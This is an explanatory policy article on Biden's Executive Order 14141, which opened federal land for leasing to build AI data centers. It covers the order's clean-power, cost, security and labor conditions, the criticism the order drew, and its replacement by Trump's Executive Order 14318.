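# Executive Order 14141: Leasing Federal Land for AI Data Centers

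## Why the White House looked to federal land for AI data centers

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, to open federal land to the largest data centers for training and running AI models. He told the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease sites to private developers, who would build at their own expense and accept conditions on clean power, cost, security and labor. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and issued Executive Order 14318 the same day, which kept the idea of building on federal land but dropped most of the conditions.

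### Power, and the wait for it

Biden's order concerned "frontier AI data centers". *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, defines these as data centers on which a company could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. The definition gives no figure for size, so the threshold rises as models improve. The White House described the data centers as "gigawatt-scale" in its announcement of the order. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the electricity demand of a city of a million people.

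An AI data center needs a lot of land, though not a remarkable amount. One large project in Pennsylvania would put 18 buildings on 700 acres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Data centers do use a remarkable amount of electricity. At least half of it powers the computers and most of the rest cools them, and demand hardly drops at night. A developer therefore needs power plants, a connection to the grid, and permits for both as well as for the buildings.

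The Biden White House did not expect money to run short. Private spending on data center construction, adjusted for inflation, had doubled in two years, officials noted in the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a short paper on power and permitting that came out on the day of the signing. What they feared was a shortage of electricity and slow approvals. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy (DOE) forecast a share of roughly 7 to 12 percent by 2028. In absolute terms, that meant a rise from 176 terawatt-hours a year to somewhere between 325 and 580. (A one-gigawatt plant takes about six weeks to generate one terawatt-hour.)

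Other forecasts in the assessment varied widely. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, expected data centers to use 9 percent of American electricity by 2030. The bank Wells Fargo expected demand from AI alone to rise from 8 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 652 in 2030. Officials attributed the spread partly to companies keeping their training plans private, and said leading AI developers' internal forecasts were even higher. Outsiders could not check those internal forecasts, and the developers stood to gain from faster construction.

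*Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly* (Parvini, 2025) quoted Tarun Chhabra, the White House coordinator for technology and national security, as expecting leading developers to want data centers of up to five gigawatts for training by around 2028. Running continuously at five gigawatts, one site would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of what all U.S. data centers used in 2023.

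New power plants also need an approved connection to the grid, called interconnection. Before approving one, the grid operator studies how the extra power would affect reliability and which upgrades it would require. In the assessment, officials put the typical time from request to operation at under two years for projects built between 2000 and 2007, and at a median of five years for those built in 2023. These figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's records of power plants, though the assessment's wording doesn't distinguish plants from data centers. The distinction matters less than it might, because a developer can usually build a data center faster than anyone can build the plant to supply it. According to the White House, nearly 2,600 gigawatts of generation and battery storage were waiting for a connection in October 2024, about twice the capacity of all the plants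 then running.

The permitting half of the diagnosis is less tidy. Washington does not expressly regulate AI data centers, as officials acknowledged in the assessment, and decisions about where they go belong mostly to states and localities. Federal permits come in with the surroundings: a transmission line across public land, a filled wetland, a nuclear reactor. The assessment gives rough times for each step:

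- about four years to build a new transmission line;
- about four years for a full federal environmental impact statement;
- one and a half to two years for a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers;
- anything up to several years for state and local approvals.

A company can seek several approvals at once, so the total wait can be shorter than the sum of these numbers. But even one of these waits is long compared with how quickly AI models were changing. Officials also had China in mind, which planned to more than double its number of data center racks by 2030 and had added a lot of new power generation in 2023.

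### What a developer gains and loses on federal land

A developer on a federal site deals with only one owner. Many DOE and military sites already have high-voltage lines and controlled entry because of their weapons or research work, and Biden told the Departments of Energy and Defense to favor land near lines with unused capacity. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* notes that public land is also exempt from state and local taxes, and argues that Congress should make developers pay an equivalent sum.

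Leasing also gave the administration a way to set conditions on AI data centers, which it had no general statute to regulate. It could write requirements into the leases, and the White House presented the duties on clean power, cost and security as contractual obligations. Companies that disliked the terms could build on private land instead, so the conditions could not be so demanding that they outweighed the advantages of the federal sites.

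The main disadvantage of using federal land is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of major actions before taking them. NEPA applies to leasing federal land because the lease is an action by a federal agency, while a company that builds on private land with private money may never be subject to it.

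The amount of environmental review a project needs depends on the expected harm. A project can skip the longer studies if it fits a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already declared to have no significant effect. Otherwise, the agency writes an environmental assessment if the effects are uncertain, or an environmental impact statement, the slowest kind of review, if it expects significant effects. In 2023 Congress capped assessments at one year and 75 pages, and statements at two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex proposals. If agencies keep to those limits, new projects would face shorter delays than the four-year average in the White House's paper.

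Biden left NEPA in place but tried to speed up the reviews it requires. He told the Defense Department to review the effects of AI data centers in general, so that later reviews of particular sites could refer to that work. He also told agencies to assign dedicated staff and look for categorical exclusions that might apply.

It is doubtful that this would make federal land quicker to build on than private land. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Perkins Coie's advice to developers, lists further burdens. Army leases give the government inspection rights and require the tenant to restore the land when the lease ends. Before offering a site, DOE must weigh its own need for the property and the interests of nearby communities and tribes. The paper concludes that building on federal land might prove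 too slow for the growth the industry wants. The advantage of federal land seems more modest. Joseph Majkut of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told S&P Global in an interview that it would give developers another option if permitting on private land proved too hard.

### Who may lease what

The Constitution gives Congress control of federal land, so an agency can lease it only as far as a statute allows. Two statutes let DOE lease land. The first, 42 U.S.C. 2201, is part of the Atomic Energy Act and applies to land the government acquired for atomic energy purposes, which includes much of DOE's land. The second, 42 U.S.C. 7256, applies only to property at a facility that DOE is closing or reconfiguring, and DOE must not need the property when it signs the lease. It also limits leases to ten years, with an exception. Ten years is short for a developer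 who must also finance a power plant, such as a nuclear reactor, whose initial license can run for forty years.

The military can lease out "non-excess" land, meaning land that the Department of Defense intends to keep, under 10 U.S.C. 2667. These leases usually run for less than five years, according to Perkins Coie's *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025), but the Secretary of Defense can agree to a longer term if they find that it serves the public interest. The Army has since invited proposals for data center leases of up to 50 years, so the five-year norm is not much of an obstacle in practice.

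By contrast, the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management often grants wind and solar projects a right of way under Title V of the Federal Land Policy and Management Act, which lets them use the land in return for rent. Geothermal projects get leases, which go to the highest qualified bidder, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Production on Federal Lands* explains. Biden's plan was to put the power plants on Interior's land and the data centers on the other two departments' land. Developers have since sought to put data centers on Interior's land too. The holder of a 2023 solar right of way beside Boulder City, Nevada, has asked the bureau to amend it for a data center, and Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026) treats the case as a trial run.

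Whether the government can lease a parcel depends largely on how it acquired the land and how it uses it now, so Biden required a legal determination for every site. A department could offer land to developers only after its secretary had found that the site was available and that the law allowed the lease.

### What an executive order can do

None of these powers came from the order. An executive order tells executive branch officials how to use authority they already have from Congress and the Constitution. Biden's order closes with the usual provisions that agencies carry it out consistent with existing law and subject to available appropriations. Biden could give data centers priority in environmental review and assign staff to the work, but he could not reduce what NEPA requires or appropriate money for more staff. The order also gave nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer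 had no claim under it if an agency missed a deadline.

A later president can also revoke an executive order by signing another one. A signed lease would have been harder to undo because it binds the government as well as the tenant. Whether Biden's conditions lasted therefore depended on whether agencies could write them into leases while the order was in force.

### Four months of drafting

The first public step toward the order was a White House roundtable with technology and power companies on 12 September 2024. According to the White House, the guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and senior executives from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The power companies AES and Exelon also attended, as did CoreWeave and QTS, which run data centers for others. They met with the secretaries of energy and commerce, the national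 security adviser Jake Sullivan, the economic adviser Lael Brainard, and the climate advisers John Podesta and Ali Zaidi.

That day the White House launched a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure under the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office to coordinate policy and give developers a single point of contact in each agency. Other measures included a DOE team to help companies find loans, tax credits and clean power, and advice on reusing closed coal plants. The measures did not include leasing federal land, and the January assessment does not recommend it either, although its introduction describes the order.

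Thirty-five public-interest groups objected to the roundtable in a letter dated 4 October, which one signatory, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2024), published. They complained that the meeting had included no climate, labor or consumer advocates, but had included Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the administration was suing under antitrust law. They argued that the data center boom was keeping coal plants open and would raise household bills, and that a policy shaped by the largest firms would entrench those firms.

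On 24 October, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which set out how the government should use AI for national security and keep the American lead in AI. The memorandum also required the National Economic Council to coordinate a study of the US AI industry's competitiveness. That instruction led to the power and permitting assessment.

In December, Wolman and Chatterjee (2024) reported in *White House weighing executive action to spur data centers* that, according to two unnamed sources, officials were considering opening federal land to data centers, letting them exceed pollution limits and giving them priority for available power. The sources also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which gives a president broad emergency powers over industry. A White House spokesperson called the account inaccurate but did not say on the record what was wrong with it. Later that month, Data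 Center Dynamics' *Biden administration to discuss fast tracking data center development* reported that the emergency-powers idea had been shelved and described a plan for data centers on federal sites that might run on natural gas at first. ARPU's *Biden Administration Considers Executive Order to Expedite AI Data Center Construction*, a summary of a Washington Post story, adds that the plan was for data centers of at least one gigawatt.

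Opposition grew with the leaks. On 15 December, Public Citizen (2024) and dozens of other groups said that, at a minimum, all new power should be renewable, technology companies should pay for it, and workers on the projects should have good wages and the right to organize. They wanted these terms written into contracts where possible, because they expected companies to seek a better deal from the incoming administration. Two days later, five Democratic senators wrote to Biden asking him to reconsider any action that would raise pollution or consumer costs (Senator Whitehouse's office, 2024).

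The order that Biden signed a month later is closer to these demands than to the December leaks. It requires leases to oblige developers to bring new clean power and bear the full cost. The groups got less than they asked for on one point, because the order's definition of "clean" includes nuclear plants and fossil plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The similarities don't show that the letters changed the order, since the White House had been promising clean power and low consumer prices since September, and the leaks may have described options that were never likely to be adopted.

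By then the larger doubt was whether and how the next administration would carry out the order. Josh Freed of Third Way, a center-left think tank, had warned in December that a different administration would use any room for interpretation in ways the drafters did not intend. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse praised the order but told reporters he doubted Trump would implement it. Its earliest deadline was 28 February 2025, more than five weeks after Biden left office.

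## What the order required of agencies and companies

Section 4 of the order sets out the leasing program. Biden gave the Departments of Energy and Defense 45 days to find land, another four months to choose companies, and the rest of 2025 to complete the permits. Companies were to start building by 1 January 2026 and reach full operation by 31 December 2027. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a guide for possible bidders by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives the goal as six frontier AI data centers, three on each department's land, all fully permitted within a year.

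### From a list of sites to a lease

By 28 February 2025, each department had to identify at least three sites, "if possible", where a company could build a frontier AI data center and clean power plants to serve it. The order counts a model as "frontier" if it matches the state of the art in either performance or the computing power used to develop it. The order covers only data centers that companies use "primarily" for AI. *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (Dockendorf, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) takes this to mean that AI accounts for most of the servers or computing.

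The order lists ten characteristics for the departments to favor "as feasible and appropriate". Preferred sites had suitable terrain, fast telecommunications links, room for access roads, and few restrictions on land use. They were also away from federally regulated waters, which can require extra permits, and had no competing national security use. The departments were to minimize harm to communities, cultural resources and endangered species, and to look near places that wanted to host a data center. They were also to favor areas that were not at risk of persistently failing federal air quality standards and where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average.

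The remaining characteristic was access to high-voltage transmission. The departments were to look for sites near lines with spare capacity, near Interior Department land suited to clean power, and near fossil plants whose grid connections a new clean plant could share or take over. They were also to look for planned power plants whose owners had an approved grid connection but had not yet sold the power or started building. A data center that bought from such a plant would pay for new generation without joining the back of the interconnection queue. The typical wait was about five years, so this was probably the order's most practical idea for meeting a 2027 date.

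Interior had until 15 March to identify land for power plants, with enough acreage, where feasible, to match the data centers' needs. Its Bureau of Land Management was to prioritize several kinds of site, including those near power lines that had at least a gigawatt of spare capacity or where upgrades could free up that much. By the same date, Interior was to designate at least five Priority Geothermal Zones, "if possible", based on their potential for geothermal power and the variety of their geology.

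All three departments then had to carry out the legal check on their sites. The order allowed for the possibility that none would pass, since its instructions on publishing sites refer to cleared sites "if any".

By 31 March, Energy and Defense were to open competitive solicitations, or public calls for proposals, and publish the sites' coordinates and technical details. Companies then had at most 30 days to pick a site and submit plans for construction, financing, eventual decommissioning, AI training, labor standards and security. That is very little time for a gigawatt-scale project, so the deadline would have favored companies that already had designs and financing ready.

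The two secretaries had until 30 June to announce any winners. The order gives them sixteen criteria, the last of which lets them consider anything else relevant to national security or the public interest. Several concern the applicant's qualifications, such as its financing, construction record, experience with permits, and the skill of its AI scientists. Others concern the project's energy and water use and its effects on other customers' bills and public health. The secretaries were also to consider plans to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices, and sign project labor agreements, which are collective bargaining agreements that set employment terms for a construction project before hiring begins.

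Biden also tried to keep the largest firms from taking every site. The secretaries had to consult the Attorney General about competition and consider whether an applicant had already won another federal site. If qualified consortia of two or more small or medium-sized organizations applied, the secretaries had to choose at least one of their proposals. The order sets no size limit and lets the departments judge size by market value, revenue or a similar measure. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, suggested that the criteria on AI training, efficiency and security might still favor large companies, since they have the resources to comply.

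A winning company could apply for a lease and the federal permits under a framework that the departments also had to finish by 30 June. The tenant could own the data center and power plants on the site and hire other companies to build or operate them.

Agencies were then to aim to issue every permit needed for construction by the end of 2025, or as soon after that as the law allowed. To save time, the Defense Department was to finish its general environmental review of AI data centers on the day the solicitations closed, or as soon as possible afterward. On schedule, that would have been about 30 April, three and a half months after the signing and well within the time limits Congress sets for longer environmental reviews. Projects would also have needed state and local approvals. Gibson Dunn noted that the order does not speed up non-federal permits for transmission lines. The order also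 does not provide for coordination with the owners of local distribution grids, which states generally regulate.

### What a tenant had to accept

The order sets out ten terms for the leases or related contracts. The first is the construction schedule, which the order calls a "target" and makes subject to legal requirements. It sets no penalty for finishing late.

The order's terms on costs were much stricter. The tenant had to pay for the clean power, any new transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews, the eventual removal of the buildings, the fair market value of the land, and any costs the project imposed on utilities and other outside parties. The departments could count payment in kind toward the price of the lease. These terms would have protected the Treasury well, but protecting electricity customers is harder. A lease could require the tenant to pay its share of a utility's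 costs, but state regulators usually decide how to divide those costs among customers.

The tenant had to follow technical standards for protecting everything at the site from theft and tampering, including the weights of AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to identify the standards with its AI Safety Institute, which evaluated advanced AI models. The Defense Department had a year to write further rules, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware on its own sites. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same rules on its land as far as the law allowed.

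Companies that owned or operated the data centers also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, agreeing to jointly research and evaluate AI models for national security and other significant risks. It covered models that a company trained, ran or stored at the site, so a model trained elsewhere but run there was still covered. The order did not set a standard for models to pass, and this requirement gave the institute no power to stop a release.

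Tenants had to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there, and to limit the involvement of anyone the secretaries considered a security concern. They also had to help the government use AI for national security. This included taking part in regular assessments of their models and offering to sell the government access for this work, on terms at least as good as market rates.

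Three of the terms ask for less:

- Tenants had to develop plans to offer spare computing to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms.
- They had to "explore" further clean energy sources, such as geothermal power and long-duration storage, and uses for waste heat.
- AI developers had to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced logic chips from American factories as far as practicable, or draw up a plan to qualify such chips for use in their data centers.

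The rule on chips applied to "AI developers owning and operating" the data centers. Dockendorf and colleagues point out that the order never defined "AI developer." A company that builds data centers and rents them to AI labs could have argued that the rule did not apply to it.

The secretaries had a lot of discretion over all ten terms, because they had to require them only as far as was legally permitted and consistent with "national defense, national security, or the public interest, as appropriate". A secretary who believed that hourly clean power would delay an important project could have cited this wording to leave the requirement out. The selection criteria had a similar qualifier. The terms were therefore closer to strong instructions to sympathetic officials than to fixed rules, and Trump's officials would be the ones applying them.

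Labor standards were weaker still. None of the ten lease terms mentions labor, although the White House's press release for the signing, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists high labor standards and prevailing wages among the leases' obligations. Labor appears only in the solicitation requirements and the selection criteria, so a winner's promises on wages would have bound it only if a department wrote them into the lease.

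### Clean power, hour by hour

The clean power requirement would have shaped the projects more than any other. The order defines clean power as electricity from sources that emit little or no carbon dioxide while operating, including solar, wind, geothermal, hydroelectric and marine energy, and nuclear fission and fusion. A fossil fuel plant also qualifies if it captures at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide each year and stores it permanently. Methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines do not affect whether a plant qualifies.

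The tenant had to secure enough clean generation for its planned needs by the time the data center was operating. The generation had to be new, so that the data center did not take existing clean power away from other customers, although the order doesn't specify whether a reopened plant would count as new. The electricity had to be deliverable to the data center and match its use in every hour. Hourly matching prevents a company from buying extra solar power at noon to offset gas power it uses at midnight, which annual matching would allow.

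The new plants also needed "capacity value", meaning that they could help meet demand when the grid was short of power. The order doesn't say how to measure it, but grid operators publish their own ratings. PJM runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* rates sun-tracking solar panels at 10 percent of their full output, ten-hour batteries at 78 percent, and nuclear plants at 96 percent.

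To illustrate hourly matching, suppose a 1 GW data center runs at 90 percent of its capacity, a steady 900 megawatts. It uses about 7.9 million megawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year.

The solar capacity needed to supply 900 megawatts depends on the panels' capacity factor, which is their actual output as a share of what they would produce at full power around the clock. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical capacity factor of large American solar plants at around 25 percent. At that rate, it would take 3.6 GW of solar (900 MW ÷ 0.25). Regional averages run from 17 to 31 percent, so the amount needed could range from 2.9 GW in the sunniest region to 5.3 GW in the least sunny.

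With 3.6 GW of solar, the company generates as much electricity over the year as it uses, but the panels produce nothing at night. Over a 14-hour night, the data center uses 900 × 14 = 12,600 megawatt-hours, which has to come from storage if solar is the only source. The batteries would need to be larger than that because they lose some energy in charging and discharging.

The seasonal drop in solar output is a bigger problem than the lack of sun at night. American solar plants ran at 31.9 percent of capacity in June 2025 but only 13.1 percent in December, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's table *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*. At the December rate, 3.6 gigawatts of solar supplies about 470 megawatts on average, roughly half of what the data center needs. A battery that holds one night's electricity cannot store enough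 of the summer surplus to cover the winter shortfall. Adding wind would help, since wind farms ran at 39.2 percent of capacity in December and 23.8 percent in August.

A company could also build far more solar than the annual total requires. *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy think tank Ember, models a system in Las Vegas with 6 GW of panels and 17,000 megawatt-hours of batteries. The system would supply 97 percent of the electricity needed for a constant 1 GW, at about $104 per megawatt-hour. At that price, electricity for the data center in the example would cost around $820 million a year. A similar system in a cloudier city might supply only 62 percent of the electricity needed.

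At least one project of this kind is under construction. In October 2025, the Emirati developer Masdar and its partner broke ground in Abu Dhabi on 5.2 GW of solar with 19 GWh of batteries. They expect it to supply 1 GW around the clock by 2027, according to the project's press release, *UAE Breaks Ground on World's First Gigascale Round-the-Clock Renewable Energy Project* (PR Newswire, 2025). If they succeed, the order's two-year construction schedule will look achievable for solar and batteries in a desert. But the release calls the project the world's largest of its kind, and the order aimed for six data centers, not all of which would be in deserts.

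Nuclear power suits a data center's steady demand much better. American reactors averaged 91.1 percent of capacity in 2025, so about 1 GW of nuclear capacity would match the example's annual use, with backup for refueling and repairs. Unit 4 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, at 1,114 megawatts, is about the right size. But its construction began in 2009 and it entered service in 2024, according to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). It and its twin cost more than $30 billion. A new reactor of this kind was not a realistic option for 2027. The order treats nuclear power as a longer project and separately requests a list of up to ten sites where new plants could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035.

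A gas plant with carbon capture can also run day and night without batteries. Google's *Our first carbon capture and storage project* describes the company's agreement to buy most of the power from Broadwing Energy, a planned plant of just over 400 megawatts in Decatur, Illinois. The example data center would need two or three plants of this size. Broadwing's developer aims to capture about 90 percent of the carbon dioxide, which leaves little margin, since a plant that captured 89 percent over a year would not meet the order's definition. Google hopes the plant will be operating by early 2030, more than two years after the order's target.

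A tenant would probably have powered the first data centers mainly with solar, wind and batteries, plus any geothermal or other clean plants already close to construction. These sources would not have covered every hour. The order sets no minimum percentage for hourly matching, so the departments would have had to decide whether 97 percent was enough and what power the tenant could use the rest of the time.

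### The rest of the order

Sections 5 to 10 set out supporting work, some of which would also have helped data centers on private land. The Energy Department was to report within 180 days on how AI data centers affect electricity prices, and to help state utility commissions design rates that would protect other customers. It was also to collect data from grid operators on spare transmission capacity and underused connections, and put the owners of those connections in touch with the winning companies. The Army Corps of Engineers was to identify which of its existing general permits could cover data centers. The Energy Department was to consider buying transformers and reselling them later, to give American manufacturers enough certainty about demand to expand. A voluntary challenge to industry included a goal that cooling and other overheads at data centers on federal sites add less than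 10 percent to the electricity used by the computers. The State Department had 90 days to plan how to work with allies on building secure AI infrastructure, and the national security adviser was to bring agencies together to promote exports of advanced nuclear technology.

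## The dispute over its conditions and the order that replaced it

Most of the reaction to Biden's order came in press statements during its first week, when nobody knew whether the next administration would keep it. Environmental and consumer groups said the most about the conditions, and the companies that would have had to meet them said much less. INCOMPAS (2025), a technology trade group that was building a coalition of AI firms, praised the plan's work on energy and infrastructure, but its statement doesn't mention model testing, labor or the cost terms. AI developers and electric utilities seem to have left no detailed public response to the conditions. Their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the conditions, since they had good reason to wait a week and deal with Trump instead.

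### Clean power

Gas was the main point of contention. The order's 90 percent capture rule excluded ordinary gas plants, but many analysts expected AI to increase demand for gas, according to Axios' *Biden AI plan leaves unresolved questions about natural gas' role*. Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican chairman of the House panel that funds DOE, told Axios that incoming Trump officials wanted to run AI data centers on nuclear power and gas. Bob Latta, another House Republican, said technology companies were discovering that they needed baseload power, which comes from plants that run around the clock.

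Environmentalists disputed that clean power would be slower. The League of Conservation Voters' *LCV Statement on Data Center Executive Order* (2025) described wind, solar and geothermal as the fastest and cheapest sources as well as the cleanest. Solar panels and batteries are quick to build but cannot easily supply power at every hour, while a gas plant with carbon capture was unlikely to be ready by 2027. The rule would have meant years of delay for a developer who planned to rely on gas, but perhaps little for one who used solar and batteries, if the department accepted less than perfect hourly matching.

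Other critics thought the rule was too generous. Karen Orenstein, in Friends of the Earth's *Move to Expand Data Centers for AI Will Worsen the Climate Crisis*, called it unwise to fast-track data centers on federal land at all. She warned that their demand for power would prolong the use of fossil fuels and revive the nuclear industry. Just Security pointed out that some geothermal developers reach the heat with fracking techniques, which strain water supplies and may cause earthquakes.

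Johanna Neumann was more pragmatic in Environment America's *Biden issues executive order to fast-track data centers for AI* (2025). She said that not all AI is worth doing, but that if the country pursues it at scale, it needs safeguards like those in the order. Her disagreement with Orenstein depends partly on what companies would have done otherwise. If they would have built the same data centers on private land and powered them with gas, moving a few to federal sites with clean power would have reduced emissions. If the federal data centers had been built in addition to those already planned, they would have competed with other projects for solar panels and grid equipment, even if they produced no emissions themselves. The first case seems more likely because so much private construction was already under way.

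### Electricity bills

Abe Scarr of the consumer group U.S. PIRG welcomed the cost terms in the same statement as Neumann. He said developers shouldn't be able to make other customers pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had asked for much the same thing in December, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk*.

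Orenstein expected household bills to rise anyway, and a clean energy advocate cited by CIO Dive complained that Biden was giving more subsidies to big technology companies. That complaint is only partly fair, because tenants had to pay fair market value for the land and pay for the agencies' environmental reviews. They would still have gained from the government's attention to their permits and from public land's exemption from state and local taxes.

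Just Security criticized the order more strongly, saying it offered few concrete ways to limit price increases for local communities. A tenant that pays for its own power plants and transmission lines can still drive up prices, because it competes with everyone else for electricity whenever its own supply falls short. The best protection was the clean power term, which required enough new generation to match the data center's use in every hour. Dropping that term would therefore have weakened protection for customers as well as for the climate.

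### Security and model testing

Will LaRivee, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that Trump should keep the order. He said that good land and priority access to energy were enticing incentives for AI companies, and that work with government safety experts and national security agencies came with them. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, argued on security grounds that building in the United States would keep adversaries from getting access to powerful systems and keep the country from depending on others for AI (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*).

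Conservatives objected to Biden's AI safety policy more broadly. Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it "overprescriptive" in the Washington Examiner but did not discuss the lease terms. Just Security warned that the order's burdens could deter private investment altogether.

This worry seems overstated for the model testing. The order set no standard for a model to pass, and a company with valuable weights would want to protect them anyway. Bidders would probably have found it harder to accept the open-ended duties, such as the limits on investors and the Defense Department's future security rules, which they would have had to agree to before seeing them. If the terms had been too demanding, the departments would have learned this from a lack of bids, but they never opened a solicitation under the order.

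### Deadlines and environmental review

LaRivee called the timeline "clear, if ambitious", but Just Security argued that having all permits ready by the end of 2025 put winning the AI race ahead of careful scrutiny. The order also gave agencies 120 days, until mid-May, to adopt categorical exclusions for AI data centers and their power supply. Just Security argued that such exclusions could hide wider environmental harm. The League of Conservation Voters wanted the data centers to go through the same environmental review as other projects.

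Biden's order did not lower the legal standard for NEPA reviews, but agencies would have had only six months to issue the permits after choosing companies by 30 June 2025. That could have been enough for a site that needed only a short environmental assessment or qualified for a categorical exclusion, but hardly for one that needed a full impact statement.

Sacha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face told Parvini that easier grid connections were "kind of a no brainer" for any administration. J. Alan Roberson, who heads the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators, said Biden could have told agencies to collect data on how much water data centers use, to help state and local officials with zoning decisions. The departments were to consider water use when choosing among bids, but that would not have produced the data Roberson wanted.

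### Six months under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, but left the data center order in place, which surprised some observers. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's AI policies, and the order mentions "clean power" a dozen times, according to Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution had told the Washington Examiner that he doubted Trump would keep the order.

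"I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," Trump told reporters that week (Shivaram, 2025), but he did not say that he supported the order's conditions. Two days before those remarks, he had hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. On 23 January he ordered officials to write an AI action plan. The utilities' trade group, the Edison Electric Institute (2025), told those officials in March that its members were committed to investing in the grid for AI.

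LaRivee thought geothermal power might save the order, because Chris Wright, Trump's nominee for energy secretary, had shown interest in it. LaRivee expected the new administration to amend the order if it wanted less emphasis on AI safety and some kinds of clean energy. Trump's officials did not amend the order and let most of its schedule lapse.

DOE came closest to following the schedule. In April, it asked companies for information about building on its land, when it should already have been taking competitive bids. Neither DOE nor the Defense Department opened a solicitation by 31 March or announced winners by 30 June. It is unclear whether Defense had chosen sites by 28 February, since the order did not require the departments to publish their sites until the solicitations opened. Defense did not offer any sites to companies under the order.

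### The July replacement

On 23 July 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order in Section 4 of Executive Order 14318. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

The description is right about climate, since the clean power term was a demanding climate requirement, but none of the ten lease terms concerned diversity, equity or inclusion. The closest provisions were probably the preference for sites away from heavily polluted communities and the selection criteria on labor. The fact sheet also gives no reason for dropping the terms on model testing, theft of weights or costs to other customers. No company had signed a lease, so the administration had no contracts to honor or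 renegotiate.

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Trump's order as published in the Federal Register, covers many more projects than Biden's. It includes AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, a tenth of the gigawatt scale Biden had in mind. It also covers power plants, transmission lines and factories that supply data centers. These qualify if their sponsor commits at least $500 million, if they add more than 100 megawatts of demand, if they protect national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates them. Most of the help the order offers is also available on private land.

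| | Biden order | Trump order |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible projects | Frontier AI data centers on DOE and Defense sites, with clean power plants to serve them | AI data centers above 100 megawatts, and related energy and equipment projects that meet a test of investment, demand or national security, or that a secretary designates |
| Power | New clean generation that matches use hour by hour | No requirement; the equipment it names includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal |
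| Who pays | The tenant pays the full cost, including costs to utilities | No rule on costs to other customers; possible federal loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Security and model testing | Protection of weights, investor checks, and joint research and testing with the AI Safety Institute | No terms on weights or model testing; security considerations for leases on military bases |
| Labor | Wages, apprentices and labor agreements count in choosing winners | No provision |
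| Chips | AI developers buy an "appropriate share" from American factories as far as practicable, or plan to qualify such chips | No duty to buy; chip factories can qualify for help |
| Deadlines | Winners by June 2025, permits by the end of 2025, full operation by the end of 2027 | Dates for agency paperwork, none for leasing or building |
| Environmental review | A general review of AI data centers, plus exclusions | Wider exclusions, and a presumption that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA |

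Trump's order doesn't ban or mention solar or wind. Its list of energy equipment refers to "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run steadily and that operators can turn up or down as needed. Developers on federal land can still choose solar and batteries, but the order doesn't require them to do so or to build any new power supply.

The funding rules changed more. Biden had expected developers to pay for everything. Trump told the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy some of what a project produces. Trump's order did not set aside any money for the program.

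Federal money can make a private project subject to NEPA, so Trump paired the offer of aid with a way to avoid the review. Under the statute, financial aid does not count as a major federal action if the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. The order tells agencies to presume they have that little control when the aid covers less than half of a project's total cost. A company building a $10 billion data center on private land could take $4.9 billion in federal loans and, on this presumption, avoid a NEPA review of the loans. The presumption would help the company much less on a federal site, because the lease is itself a federal action and the company would need an exclusion to avoid a longer review.

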